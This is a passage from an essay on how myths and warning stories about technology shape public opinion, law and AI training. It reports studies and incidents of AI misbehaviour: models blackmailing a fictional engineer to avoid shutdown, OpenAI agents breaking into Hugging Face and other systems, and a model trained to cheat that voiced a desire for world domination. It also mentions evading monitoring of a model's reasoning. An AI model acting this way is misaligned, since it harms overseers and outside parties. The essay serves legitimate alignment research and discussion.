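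Drexler's warning about grey goo concerned a technology that has never arrived. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he imagined a machine the size of a large molecule that copies itself in 1,000 seconds. If the raw material did not run out, there would be 68 billion of them after ten hours, and within two days they would outweigh the Earth. He feared that such machines might consume the living world. The chemist Richard Smalley replied that nobody could build them, because the machine's fingers would be too fat and sticky to put single atoms in place. By 2004 Drexler wished he had never coined the phrase. He and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular factories would not need free-roaming machines that copy themselves, and that someone would have to build a dangerous one on purpose. They were more worried about weapons. Drexler did not withdraw the claim that runaway copying was physically possible,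 so the warning became less urgent without anyone refuting it.

### What survivors can learn from surviving

The record will never include a human extinction, because nobody would be left to write it down. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people who estimate the risk of a natural catastrophe from its past frequency will therefore put it too low. In the paper's example, a gigantic volcanic eruption has a 50 per cent chance of happening in some period, and humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving one. Out of 100 such worlds, 50 have no eruption, and people survive in five of the other 50. Only five of the 55 worlds with survivors have had an eruption, so survivors who took that for the true rate would put the chance at 9 per cent instead of 50.

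Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, answers that the survivors have overlooked a second piece of evidence, their own existence. If deadly eruptions were common, life would probably have ended long ago, so its survival suggests that such eruptions are rare. He argues that the two effects cancel out, and that a long record is as good a guide to how often eruptions happen as a long series of tosses is to whether a coin is fair.

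Thomas's argument is persuasive, but it depends on a long record, and people have had nuclear weapons for only 81 years. If the chance of a war that killed everyone had been 10 per cent a year, humanity would have had about a 1 in 5,000 chance of surviving this long. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of survival would have been 44 per cent, and at 0.1 per cent a year, 92 per cent. Survival therefore rules out an annual risk of 10 per cent but does little to distinguish 1 per cent from 0.1 per cent. Capable AI agents have existed for a much shorter time, so the fact that they have not killed everyone is even weaker evidence of low risk.

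Suppose that sceptics could name 20 technologies that might have destroyed civilisation, none of which did. If each had carried a 50 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of avoiding disaster all 20 times would be about one in a million. At 20 per cent each, it would be about one in 87, and at 10 per cent, about one in eight. The argument from failed prophecies therefore works well against people who say that disaster is probable, but less well against Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent, especially at the lower end.

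Even this is generous to the sceptics, because it counts every disaster that did not happen as evidence that the danger was small. Of the six warnings in the table, only Teller's was plainly false throughout. If sceptics removed the warnings that people heeded and those that are still open, their list of 20 might shrink to ten. A 10 per cent risk of disaster in each of those ten cases would leave about a one-in-three chance that no disaster occurred. Keeping the heeded warnings on the list would mean assuming that people will respond to AI as well as they responded to the hole in the ozone layer. Sceptics would also have to assume that AI resembles the technologies on the list, and such assumptions can fail, as they did when the 1976 flu virus did not behave like earlier strains.

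### Who paid

The fifth claim in a Promethean framing is that the harm falls on the makers. This was often true in early work with radiation. Clarence Dally, who tested X-ray tubes for Thomas Edison, died in 1904 after surgeons had amputated both his arms, and Marie Curie died in 1934 of a blood disease that her work had probably caused. Sabin von Sochocky, who invented a glowing radium paint for watch dials, died of radium poisoning in 1928. But radium poisoning also killed many of the young women his company had employed to paint the dials, after supervisors had taught them to sharpen their brushes with their lips.

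Laboratory infections follow a similar pattern. In 1967 a virus from imported monkeys infected people in laboratories in Marburg, Frankfurt and Belgrade, and seven people died, mostly laboratory workers. When anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant at Sverdlovsk in 1979, the wind carried it over part of the city, and at least 66 people died. Makers tend to suffer when they handle something dangerous before anyone understands it, and other people tend to suffer once it escapes or goes on sale.

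Leaded petrol did both kinds of harm on a much larger scale. Thomas Midgley, who discovered in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines knocking, had to take time off with lead poisoning. In 1924 five workers died at a New Jersey plant that made the compound, and Midgley responded by washing his hands in it in front of reporters. Cars then spread lead through the world's cities for decades, harming the brains of children who had no connection to the industry. Leaded petrol has its own chapter in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of mostly ignored warnings. In some of those cases, companies hid or disregarded evidence of risk, according to PreventionWeb.

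The bomb makers mostly escaped harm from their invention too. Fallout from the 1954 test at Bikini landed on the people of Rongelap, another of the Marshall Islands, and on a Japanese fishing boat, whose radio operator died. Robert Oppenheimer, to whom some AI makers compare themselves, lost his security clearance that year, partly for having opposed the hydrogen bomb. His punishment by the government was closer to Zeus's punishment of Prometheus than to an inventor being harmed by his own invention.

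The makers of AI have so far been luckier than Dally. OpenAI's agents broke into its own research systems, but they also broke into other organisations' systems. If AI killed everyone, its makers would die too, but in any smaller disaster the person hurt is more likely to be a customer or a stranger, so companies should not expect the fear of being hurt to keep them careful.

### What it takes to take something back

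People have withdrawn harmful technologies, though usually slowly. With CFCs and leaded petrol, they gave up only one ingredient and kept their refrigerators and cars. Every country has joined the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to phase out CFCs. Agreement was easier because a few large companies made most of the gases and could sell substitutes. The treaty also encouraged countries to join by restricting trade with those that stayed out and, later, paying poorer ones to switch. Leaded petrol took far longer. American regulators began to push it out in the 1970s, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped only in 2021.

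The pause before Asilomar worked because few laboratories could do the experiments, most of them depended on public grants, and nobody yet had a product to sell. The biologists also promised each other a delay of only months, which was much easier to keep than a permanent ban.

Governments have limited the spread of nuclear weapons, though they haven't abolished them. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine have them today, and South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make and which inspectors can count. The knowledge of how to make weapons can also be lost. In the 2000s, American officials wanted more of a secret material called Fogbank for an old warhead, but they had kept few records of how to make it and most of the people who knew had retired. Relearning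 the process took years.

Nobody can count the copies of a published AI model the way inspectors count uranium. But training the most capable models still takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Governments could count those chips instead, which gives them some chance of holding back the next model.

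## What the tales do to public opinion and policy

Governments will count chips only if enough voters or officials want them to. Pinker, Andreessen and many critics of the AI companies assume that frightening stories affect what people want. They may be right, but the stories could also be a sign of fear rather than its cause. Someone who calls AI a genie may have become afraid because of the story, or may have been afraid already and used the first word that fitted. Researchers can't tell which from a survey, because it records only what people say, but they can test whether the story causes fear by choosing at random who hears it.

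### What the stories contain

*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveys 300 fiction and non-fiction works and sorts what people imagine AI will do into four hopes, each with a matching fear.

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
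| Gratification: AI fulfils people's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turns against us |

In their account, whether each hope turns into its matching fear depends on control. A machine that does all the work benefits people who can direct it and threatens those who can't. *R.U.R.* covers two of the four pairs: the head of the factory promises a world without work, people stop having children, and then the robots revolt. But of the four fears, only an uprising requires machines to turn against people. Workers can lose their jobs and friends can lose interest in each other even if every machine does exactly what its owner asks.

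Some specialists think these stories give the public a distorted picture of AI. Participants in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* complained that the dominant ones come from science fiction rather than from the state of the technology. One praised the "wonderful stories" in books by Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark, but added that a danger that is easy to talk about may not be the greatest one. These are informed opinions rather than measurements of the stories' effects.

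Cave and Dihal drew mainly on works familiar in the English-speaking West, and most of the experiments below used American participants. In *Imagining AI* (2023), a collection that Cave and Dihal helped to edit, Bing Song argues that Chinese philosophy never placed humans so firmly above the rest of the world, so a smarter machine is less of a threat to their status. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues surveyed 467 people in seven countries in 2007 and found that Americans were the most positive about robots. The Japanese were less positive than people often expect of a country whose best-known fictional robot, Astro Boy, is a hero.

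Attitudes to AI differ widely between countries. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about it, compared with 16 per cent of South Koreans. Stories might explain part of that gap, although South Koreans have also seen the *Terminator* films. Differences in the economy or in public trust in government might contribute too.

### What people say about AI

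In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked nearly 13,000 Americans for the best metaphor for how AI works, by having them complete the sentence "AI is like ... because ..." in their own words. They recruited about a thousand people a month, for twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024, and got 11,790 usable answers. Software grouped similar answers together, and the researchers merged these groups into 20.

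The most common comparisons were with a tool or a brain (10 per cent each) and a search engine (9 per cent). Genies, wizards and fortune-tellers together made up 4 per cent, gods about 1 per cent, and characters from folklore, such as Icarus, the devil and the fairy godmother, also about 1 per cent. These three groups contain 717 answers, about 6 per cent of the total, and many of those answers are friendly. People who chose the genie were mostly thinking of its powers.

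Among the published examples, the answer closest to the Prometheus story compares AI to giving a caveman an object that makes fire and wheels. The person who gave it worries that the caveman will never learn to make them himself, not that he will do harm with the object.

The 6 per cent figure probably understates how many Americans think of AI in terms of the old tales. The question was about how AI *works*, which leads people to mention calculators. Answers that mentioned the Terminator were counted in a separate group for robots, which made up 8 per cent. The last answers also date from almost two years before the break-in at Hugging Face.

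The comparisons became warmer and more human-like over the period. Cheng and colleagues measured this by using a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would suit each sentence better than "it", and by comparing the wording with lists of words for warmth and competence. Human-like metaphors increased by 34 per cent and implied warmth by 41 per cent, while implied competence fell by 8 per cent. More people called AI a teacher, a friend or an assistant. These changes came in the months after hundreds of researchers and company heads signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI, which evidently did not stop people from describing chatbots as friends.

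People who compared AI to a god trusted it more and were more willing to use it, while those who called it a thief trusted it less. This fits Vinsel's complaint about criti-hype better than it fits the assumption that grand comparisons frighten people. But the choice of metaphor explained little of the variation in trust. Demographic differences and how often people used AI accounted for 12 per cent, the metaphor added only 3 percentage points, and measures of how human-like, warm and competent the metaphor sounded added another 6. People who already trust AI may also choose flattering comparisons for it.

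Direct questions about fear give a gloomier picture. According to *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveys of the American public consistently find more concern than excitement, though many people choose "equally concerned and excited" when offered that option. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2023, and was still 50 per cent in 2025. *Frankenstein* has been in print since 1818, so its existence can't explain a two-year rise. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a likelier cause, although it may also have led journalists to retell the old tales more often.

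The metaphors don't reveal much about what people fear. Making Science Public (2025), a blog about the language of science, lists Pandora's box among the vaguer metaphors for AI's risks and explains it as "unspecified dangers". Someone who uses it may be thinking of lost jobs, faked photographs or the end of the world.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiments on whether a metaphor can change people's views on policy are about crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in Addison, an invented city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same crime figures. When the students suggested what Addison should do, 74 per cent of the beast group favoured enforcement, such as more police and tougher sentences,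 compared with 56 per cent of the virus group. The others favoured reforms such as better schools.

In a second experiment, with 253 people, the two reports differed by a single word, and the results were 71 per cent and 54 per cent. Hardly anyone thought the metaphor had influenced them, and most people cited the statistics instead.

The metaphor had no effect when it came in the last sentence of the report. Thinking of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report without the metaphor also had no effect. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor works by shaping how people take in what follows. If the same is true of AI, mentioning Pandora in a column's headline should influence readers more than mentioning her at the end.

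*Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) found a similar effect when people chose from a list of measures. Other researchers could not reproduce it. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) points out that the rest of the report was full of phrases such as "defense systems have weakened", which suit a beast or a virus equally well and could have strengthened either metaphor. The earlier experiments also had no neutral version for comparison.

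Steen and colleagues therefore added a version that called crime "a problem", and wrote others without the supporting phrases. In two of their four experiments, they also asked participants for their opinions before showing them the report. The metaphor made no difference in any of the four. Reading about crime increased support for enforcement whichever word the report used. The first three experiments had only about 250 participants each, too few to rule out a small effect, so Steen and colleagues made the fourth large enough to detect one.

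Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) continued the dispute in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, reporting that public opinion on crime had since shifted but that the metaphors still had some influence. The effect is probably either small or dependent on details of wording that nobody has fully worked out. Even in the original experiment, most people in both groups wanted enforcement.

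There is another reason to doubt that the result carries over to Pandora or Prometheus. Before their main experiments, Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked 28 people how to deal with a real beast or virus. Everyone asked about the beast wanted to catch it and cage or kill it, and everyone asked about the virus wanted to find its source and prevent its spread. The metaphors could suggest policies because people agreed about what to do in the literal case. It is much less clear what to do about Pandora's jar once it is open. The tales of the broom and the golem at least include a remedy, since someone can learn the word that stops the broom or remove the holy name from the golem.

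### Experiments on stories about AI

In her University of Delaware master's thesis, *From Skynet to Siri*, Obozintsev (2018) tested a framing close to the Promethean one. She first examined 64 news items about AI from three newspapers and a cable channel. Most of the coverage was positive, and the two most common frames were social progress and "Pandora's box/Frankenstein's monster/runaway science". She then gave students an article that used one of these frames, both or neither.

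The Pandora frame on its own had no discernible effect on the students' emotions or opinions. The article that combined both frames produced stronger positive emotions. Obozintsev suggests that people warm to a technology when a writer praises it and also acknowledges their worries, which is plausible. But she tested many outcomes and only one changed, so the result may be due to chance. The study also used only students at one university and took place four years before ChatGPT's release.

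Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three much larger experiments, with 10,800 people in all. Participants in the first and third were American, and half of those in the second were British. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject rather than tone.

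The table shows how much the catastrophic headlines changed people's ratings. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, a few will look significant by chance, so they corrected for this. An asterisk marks the results that remained significant after the correction.

| What people rated | Scale | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI's capacity to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
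| AI's capacity to cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capacity to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capacity to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Reading about catastrophe slightly increased people's belief in it, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently make them less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, and in February it made them a little more worried. The only sign that it distracted people from these immediate harms was a 0.42 fall in worry in May, which narrowly missed significance after correction and did not recur in the larger June experiment. People also thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read.

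This is good evidence against the claim that doom stories distract readers from other harms. It is weaker evidence about editors and legislators, because a parliamentary committee with time for only one hearing has to choose between two harms, while a reader can worry about both.

Campaigners worry instead that talk of extinction doesn't move people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that it has failed to produce lasting public pressure because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't see their own place in the story. They say concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, and they report message tests that support this. Their finding is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's, since a person's questionnaire answers can shift by a quarter of a point without that person writing to a politician.

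None of these experiments used the story of Prometheus. Obozintsev's frame combined Pandora with Frankenstein, so it can't show whether a tale about a gift and a tale about a creature lead people towards different policies. Nearly every adult in Britain or America has heard of Frankenstein's monster, so the control groups already knew such stories too. The experiments therefore measure the effect of one more reminder. A lifetime of such stories could have a much larger effect that no half-hour study would detect.

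Researchers could run a better test fairly cheaply by writing four versions of one factual account of the Hugging Face break-in. Three would open with a sentence comparing the agents to Prometheus's fire, the apprentice's broom or Frankenstein's creature, and the fourth would have no comparison. Researchers could then ask people who was to blame and what the government should do. Detecting a small effect would take about 1,100 people, roughly a tenth of the number that Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

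### From a comparison to a rule

A story could also affect policy without changing public opinion, if it reached the right official or judge. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (2023), Matthijs Maas describes five routes by which a metaphor can influence how a society handles a technology:

- It can affect what people invent. Calling the electric car a "computer on wheels" reportedly helped to keep engineers interested after General Motors cancelled its EV1.
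- It can affect what scholars study. Legal scholars engaged more productively with software, some argue, because code resembles legal text.
- It can put a problem on the agenda. Campaigners against blinding lasers and landmines succeeded partly by dwelling on the injuries, but a similar approach has done less against "killer robots".
- It can make some remedies look more natural than others. People in early debates about nanotechnology often compared it to asbestos and genetically modified organisms.
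- It can help legislators and judges fit a new technology into an old legal category.

One of Maas's examples comes from cybernetics, Wiener's own field. In the early 1950s, Soviet campaigners denounced it as a "bourgeois pseudoscience", and Marxist-Leninist philosophers rejected the comparison between people and machines that it relied on. Soviet researchers came to treat computers as tools to think with rather than machines that think, and the country's Academy of Sciences did not recognise the term "AI" until 1987. But the Communist Party opposed the metaphor, so it is hard to say how much the words alone mattered. Most of the evidence for the five routes has this weakness, because we cannot observe what would have happened with a different metaphor.

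Maas also lists 55 analogies for AI, grouped by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for or what effects it has. Prometheus, Pandora and Frankenstein have no entries of their own, though Maas does not claim that the list is complete. The list does include "God-like AI" and the demon, which both emphasise a force beyond human understanding or control. "Mind children" points to the duties of a parent, in line with Latour's view. Fire appears with electricity and the internal combustion engine, where it raises questions about industry and inequality. As in Altman's comparison, fire here is a useful technology, and Prometheus's punishment is left out.

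Comparing search engines to newspapers clearly affected American law. In 1974 the Supreme Court held, in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo*, that Florida could not force a newspaper to print replies from political candidates it had criticised. In 2006 Christopher Langdon sued Google and other companies for refusing his political advertisements. The next year a federal court in Delaware relied on the newspaper case and held that the companies had a similar right to choose what they published. Maas notes that American courts of that period tended to think of search engines in this way. If the judge had compared the companies to a telephone company, which generally has to serve everyone, Langdon's case would have looked much stronger. However, the judge may have found the claim weak first and chosen the comparison afterwards.

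For chatbots, the choice of analogy may determine who is liable for a false statement. Section 230, an American law of 1996, protects online services from liability for what their users post. Suppose a chatbot falsely tells someone that a local teacher has a conviction for theft. The company might claim this protection if the chatbot is like a search engine, which passes on what others have written, but if it is more like an author, the company is responsible for its words and the teacher can sue. In 2023 the Supreme Court decided two cases that could have clarified how far the protection extends to recommendations made by algorithms, but it left the question open.

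A judge can test these comparisons against the facts. If no website ever said that the teacher was a thief, the chatbot wasn't passing on anyone's statement, so the analogy with a search engine fails. The newspaper comparison has also met resistance. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to sue the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide, partly on the theory that its app was a defective product. The judge declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

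The metaphor of AI as a "product" may have influenced AI law more than any myth, though most people would not notice that it is a metaphor. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI* reports that researchers who studied the language around the European Union's AI Act found mostly bland metaphors, such as a journey, a war and a tool. Maas warns that treating AI as a product leads regulators to overlook risks that arise during development. A tale about a creature made in a laboratory would at least have drawn attention to that stage. The AI Act largely leaves out the research and testing that a company does before it puts a system on the market, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of this kind.

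Occasionally a story reaches someone with the power to act on it. In June 1983 President Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer that then tries to start a nuclear war because it mistakes the war for a game. According to Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan asked his senior general whether anything like this could really happen. A week later the general reported that the problem was much worse than the president thought, and in September 1984 Reagan signed the first presidential directive on computer security. The directive addressed break-ins like the teenager's, but not the computer's confusion about what counts as winning, which Wiener would have considered the main point.

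In 2023, before he signed an executive order on AI safety, President Biden watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about an AI that escapes its makers. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, who watched it with him, told the Associated Press that Biden "saw plenty more to worry about". But Biden had also seen fake images of himself and his dog and heard a cloned voice, so he might well have signed the order without the film.

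## Whether the tales influence AI developers and the models they train

Companies train language models on much of what people have published about AI, including film plots, newspaper columns about Pandora and research papers on how an AI might deceive its makers. Some researchers suspect that models learn to misbehave from this text, a hypothesis they call self-fulfilling misalignment. Researchers can test it by training the same model with and without such text. It is harder to find out whether the stories also drew people such as Sam Altman into building AI, because researchers can't run a similar experiment on a person's upbringing.

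### How a model could learn the part

In its first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to continue text. To do this well, it has to learn how people and characters of many kinds behave. If a passage begins with Sherlock Holmes examining a hat, a good continuation contains a clever deduction. If it begins with a spaceship's computer discovering that the crew plans to disconnect it, the computer will probably resist, as computers in films often do.

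The makers then train the model on conversations in which an AI assistant gives good answers, so that the model responds as that assistant would. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes this training as selecting and refining the assistant from among the many characters that the model learned to simulate in the first stage. But no company can write examples for every situation, and when the examples don't cover one, the model may fall back on what its training text suggests about AIs in general.

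Anthropic's *Persona selection model* names HAL 9000 (the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*) and the Terminator as "concerning baggage" for an AI assistant. Both come from creature tales. Gift tales and wish tales should matter much less here, because they contain hardly any role that an AI could take on. Prometheus is a thief, his fire does nothing by itself, and Goethe's broom never speaks.

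Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, stated the hypothesis in a March 2025 essay, *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*. His main example is a blog post warning that powerful models will probably have bad goals. He thinks a powerful model that learns to predict such a post becomes more likely to adopt bad goals itself. He also fears that such text could help a model evade its developers' monitoring. But he called the problem "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

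One commenter on his essay suggested training a small model on gloomy documents about AI to see whether it got worse. Someone replied that similar evidence already existed and asked for a harder test that would scatter the gloomy text through a model's ordinary training data.

### Adding and removing text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than the leading commercial models. They trained each one on about 550 billion tokens (pieces of text roughly the length of a short word), at a cost of about $35,000. One model got ordinary web text. For another, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI and of fictional villains such as HAL. The rest got ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of computer-written documents in which AIs facing important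 decisions either misbehave or behave well.

The researchers then asked each model thousands of questions with two possible answers. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own goals. The table shows how often the models chose the bad answer. Questions are "matched" if the researchers had generated documents about similar situations. The last column gives results after further training as an assistant, with an instruction that the model is helpful, honest and harmless.

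| Text about AI in the first stage of training | Matched questions | Other questions | Matched questions, after assistant training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misbehaving AIs added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Misbehaving AIs added only near the end | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Well-behaved AIs added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
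| Well-behaved AIs added only near the end | 6% | 4% | 14% |

Good examples clearly had the largest effect. Bad examples spread throughout training raised the rate by only 6 percentage points on the matched questions and made no difference on the others, but they had a much larger effect when they came near the end of training.

The figure of 45 per cent for ordinary text is hard to interpret because a model that answered at random would score about 50. A model that always picked the first answer would also score 50, since the researchers asked each question with the answers in both orders. The model trained on ordinary text had the strongest tendency to choose by position, so some of its apparently malicious answers may reflect confusion. Of the models in the table, only the one that got bad examples near the end scored clearly worse than chance.

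Assistant training reduced these differences without removing them. Surprisingly, the model with bad examples throughout finished at 21 per cent, better than the model that had only ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train out later. This seriously complicates efforts to clean the training data, because the effect of a frightening document seems to depend on when it appears in training and what training follows.

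The experiment also doesn't show how much fiction matters, because the added documents ranged from mock research papers to science fiction passages, and the filter removed both fact and fiction. In a side experiment, the researchers added only stories, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, and these worked much less well than documents about specific dilemmas. If stories about kind AIs have so little effect on a small model, stories about evil AIs might not have much either. Tice and colleagues point out that most of the words in stories go to plot and scenery, and that larger models might learn more from them.

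### Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail

In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude and other companies' models would sometimes blackmail a fictional engineer to stop him from shutting them down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have accidentally encouraged blackmail, the habit might have spread from training on other tasks, or the safety training might have left a gap.

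They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of that training had consisted of ordinary conversations, so it did not prepare Claude to act as an agent with access to a company's email. They think that in this unfamiliar setting Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as an AI in such a story would. They say it "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction.

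There is some evidence for this. In one such test, Claude misbehaved more often when the AI had a different name, as if Claude had stepped out of its trained role. The researchers also trained models on new stories about well-behaved AIs, none of them about blackmail, and the models behaved better. A large set of these stories, together with documents about the constitution (Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave), cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

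News coverage was less cautious. The headline of Leistner (2026), *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, leaves out "most likely". Anthropic's own wording contributed to this. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* reports that the company attributed the behaviour primarily to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

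But good stories can correct misbehaviour that science fiction did not cause. To show that science fiction was responsible, Anthropic would have had to remove it from the training data and train Claude again. A remedy without any fiction also worked. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. Misbehaviour across three tests, including the one about blackmail, fell from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent. This fits the idea that the safety training had a gap, whatever had shaped Claude's behaviour there before.

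According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since October 2025 has scored zero on the test, but a low score does not guarantee good behaviour in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored close to zero after training on similar scenarios, yet misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes newer failures, in which models from several companies sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled material and coached whistleblowers. Films about evil computers rarely involve mislabelling, so they seem unlikely to explain all of these failures.

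### Rewards and later training

Rewards can also teach a model to misbehave. OpenAI found this when it traced the habits of the Hugging Face agents to its own training, and those habits can be explained without tales of evil robots.

Stories and rewards may also jointly shape a model's behavior. Anthropic found that a model it had trained to cheat on programming tasks went on to express a desire for world domination. When the trainers explicitly asked for the cheating, the model no longer expressed that desire. Anthropic compares this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and one who learns the part of a bully in a school play. On this account, the model learns to cheat from the reward and picks up a cheater's other traits from its training text.

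Later training can also undo what a model picked up from documents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* discusses the hypothesis and tests the effect of adding documents about AI behaviour between the first and last stages of training. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI found the effects tended to disappear when a model was learning to reason through problems, and that they brought no clear improvement in more realistic tests.

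Baines and colleagues ran their own experiments on models of up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns trading voyages to crews. The clerk's charter gives priority to qualified crews that have had the least work, and does not mention price. They trained a model on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest. When the charter's choice and the cheapest choice later differed, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When they repeated the process with 164 of the examples changed to favour the cheapest crew over the charter, the figure fell to 13 per cent. In conversation, this model still endorsed the charter about as readily as before.

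Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefits of their documents survived later training. The results may not conflict, because that training rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. Assigning crews in an imaginary sea is also very different from blackmail. Still, if 164 examples can outweigh 190 million tokens of good advice, a company that accidentally rewards cheating can't expect uplifting stories to counteract it. The same result suggests that any influence *The Terminator* has on a model need not last either.

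### Whether to stop giving warnings

If Turner is right, someone who publishes a warning about AI may slightly increase the danger while trying to reduce it. One comment on Turner's essay predicts that people will use his idea as a "cheap rhetorical cudgel" against anyone who worries about AI. A company would have a motive to do this, because it could then blame its critics for its product's behaviour.

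Self-censorship looks like a poor remedy, given how much text the experiment used. Tice and colleagues added more than 5 billion tokens about misbehaving AIs, equivalent to about 2.5 million essays of 1,500 words, to get their 6-point increase. One more column about Pandora will hardly change a model, though it might persuade a reader. A tenth as much text had a larger effect when added near the end of training, but only a developer can decide what goes in at that stage.

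Warnings can even be useful as training data. Many of the good examples that Tice and colleagues added describe an AI that considers doing something harmful and decides against it, so they have to discuss the harm. The results suggest that adding such examples works better than only removing bad ones. The researchers make an exception for detailed accounts of how people monitor a model's reasoning, which might help a model work out when someone is watching. It seems sensible for authors to keep such details away from the programs that collect training data, although a commenter on Turner's essay concedes that no method is foolproof.

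Developers have tried more ambitious remedies than filtering. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the principles they should follow, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which principles the documents described. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) starts earlier, at the beginning of training. It adds first-person reflections on values to about a tenth of the training documents, so that the model is exposed to the desired character long before it becomes an assistant.

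Baines and colleagues found a limit to this approach too. When examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules, documents about all seven raised one model's compliance with the other two from 19 to 53 per cent. Despite the improvement, few people would want an AI agent that follows such rules only about half the time.

### Founders who feared AI

Several people worried about AI before or soon after founding AI companies. Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and told an interviewer the following year that AI was his "number one risk for this century". In June 2014, Elon Musk told CNBC that he had invested in DeepMind and another AI company to keep an eye on the technology, and he mentioned *The Terminator*. That October, he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that developing AI was like summoning a demon. He helped found OpenAI in December 2015.

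Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May he emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", after the American programme to build the atomic bomb. The former OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic in 2021 gave a similar reason. *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), published by the company, says they expected AI to have an enormous effect and were not confident it would go well.

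In February 2023 Altman posted on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a pessimist about AI, had done more than anyone else to accelerate the arrival of human-level AI. Altman said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in it, helped DeepMind raise money and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment*, an online discussion, links to this post as a possible case of a warning that helped cause what it warned against.

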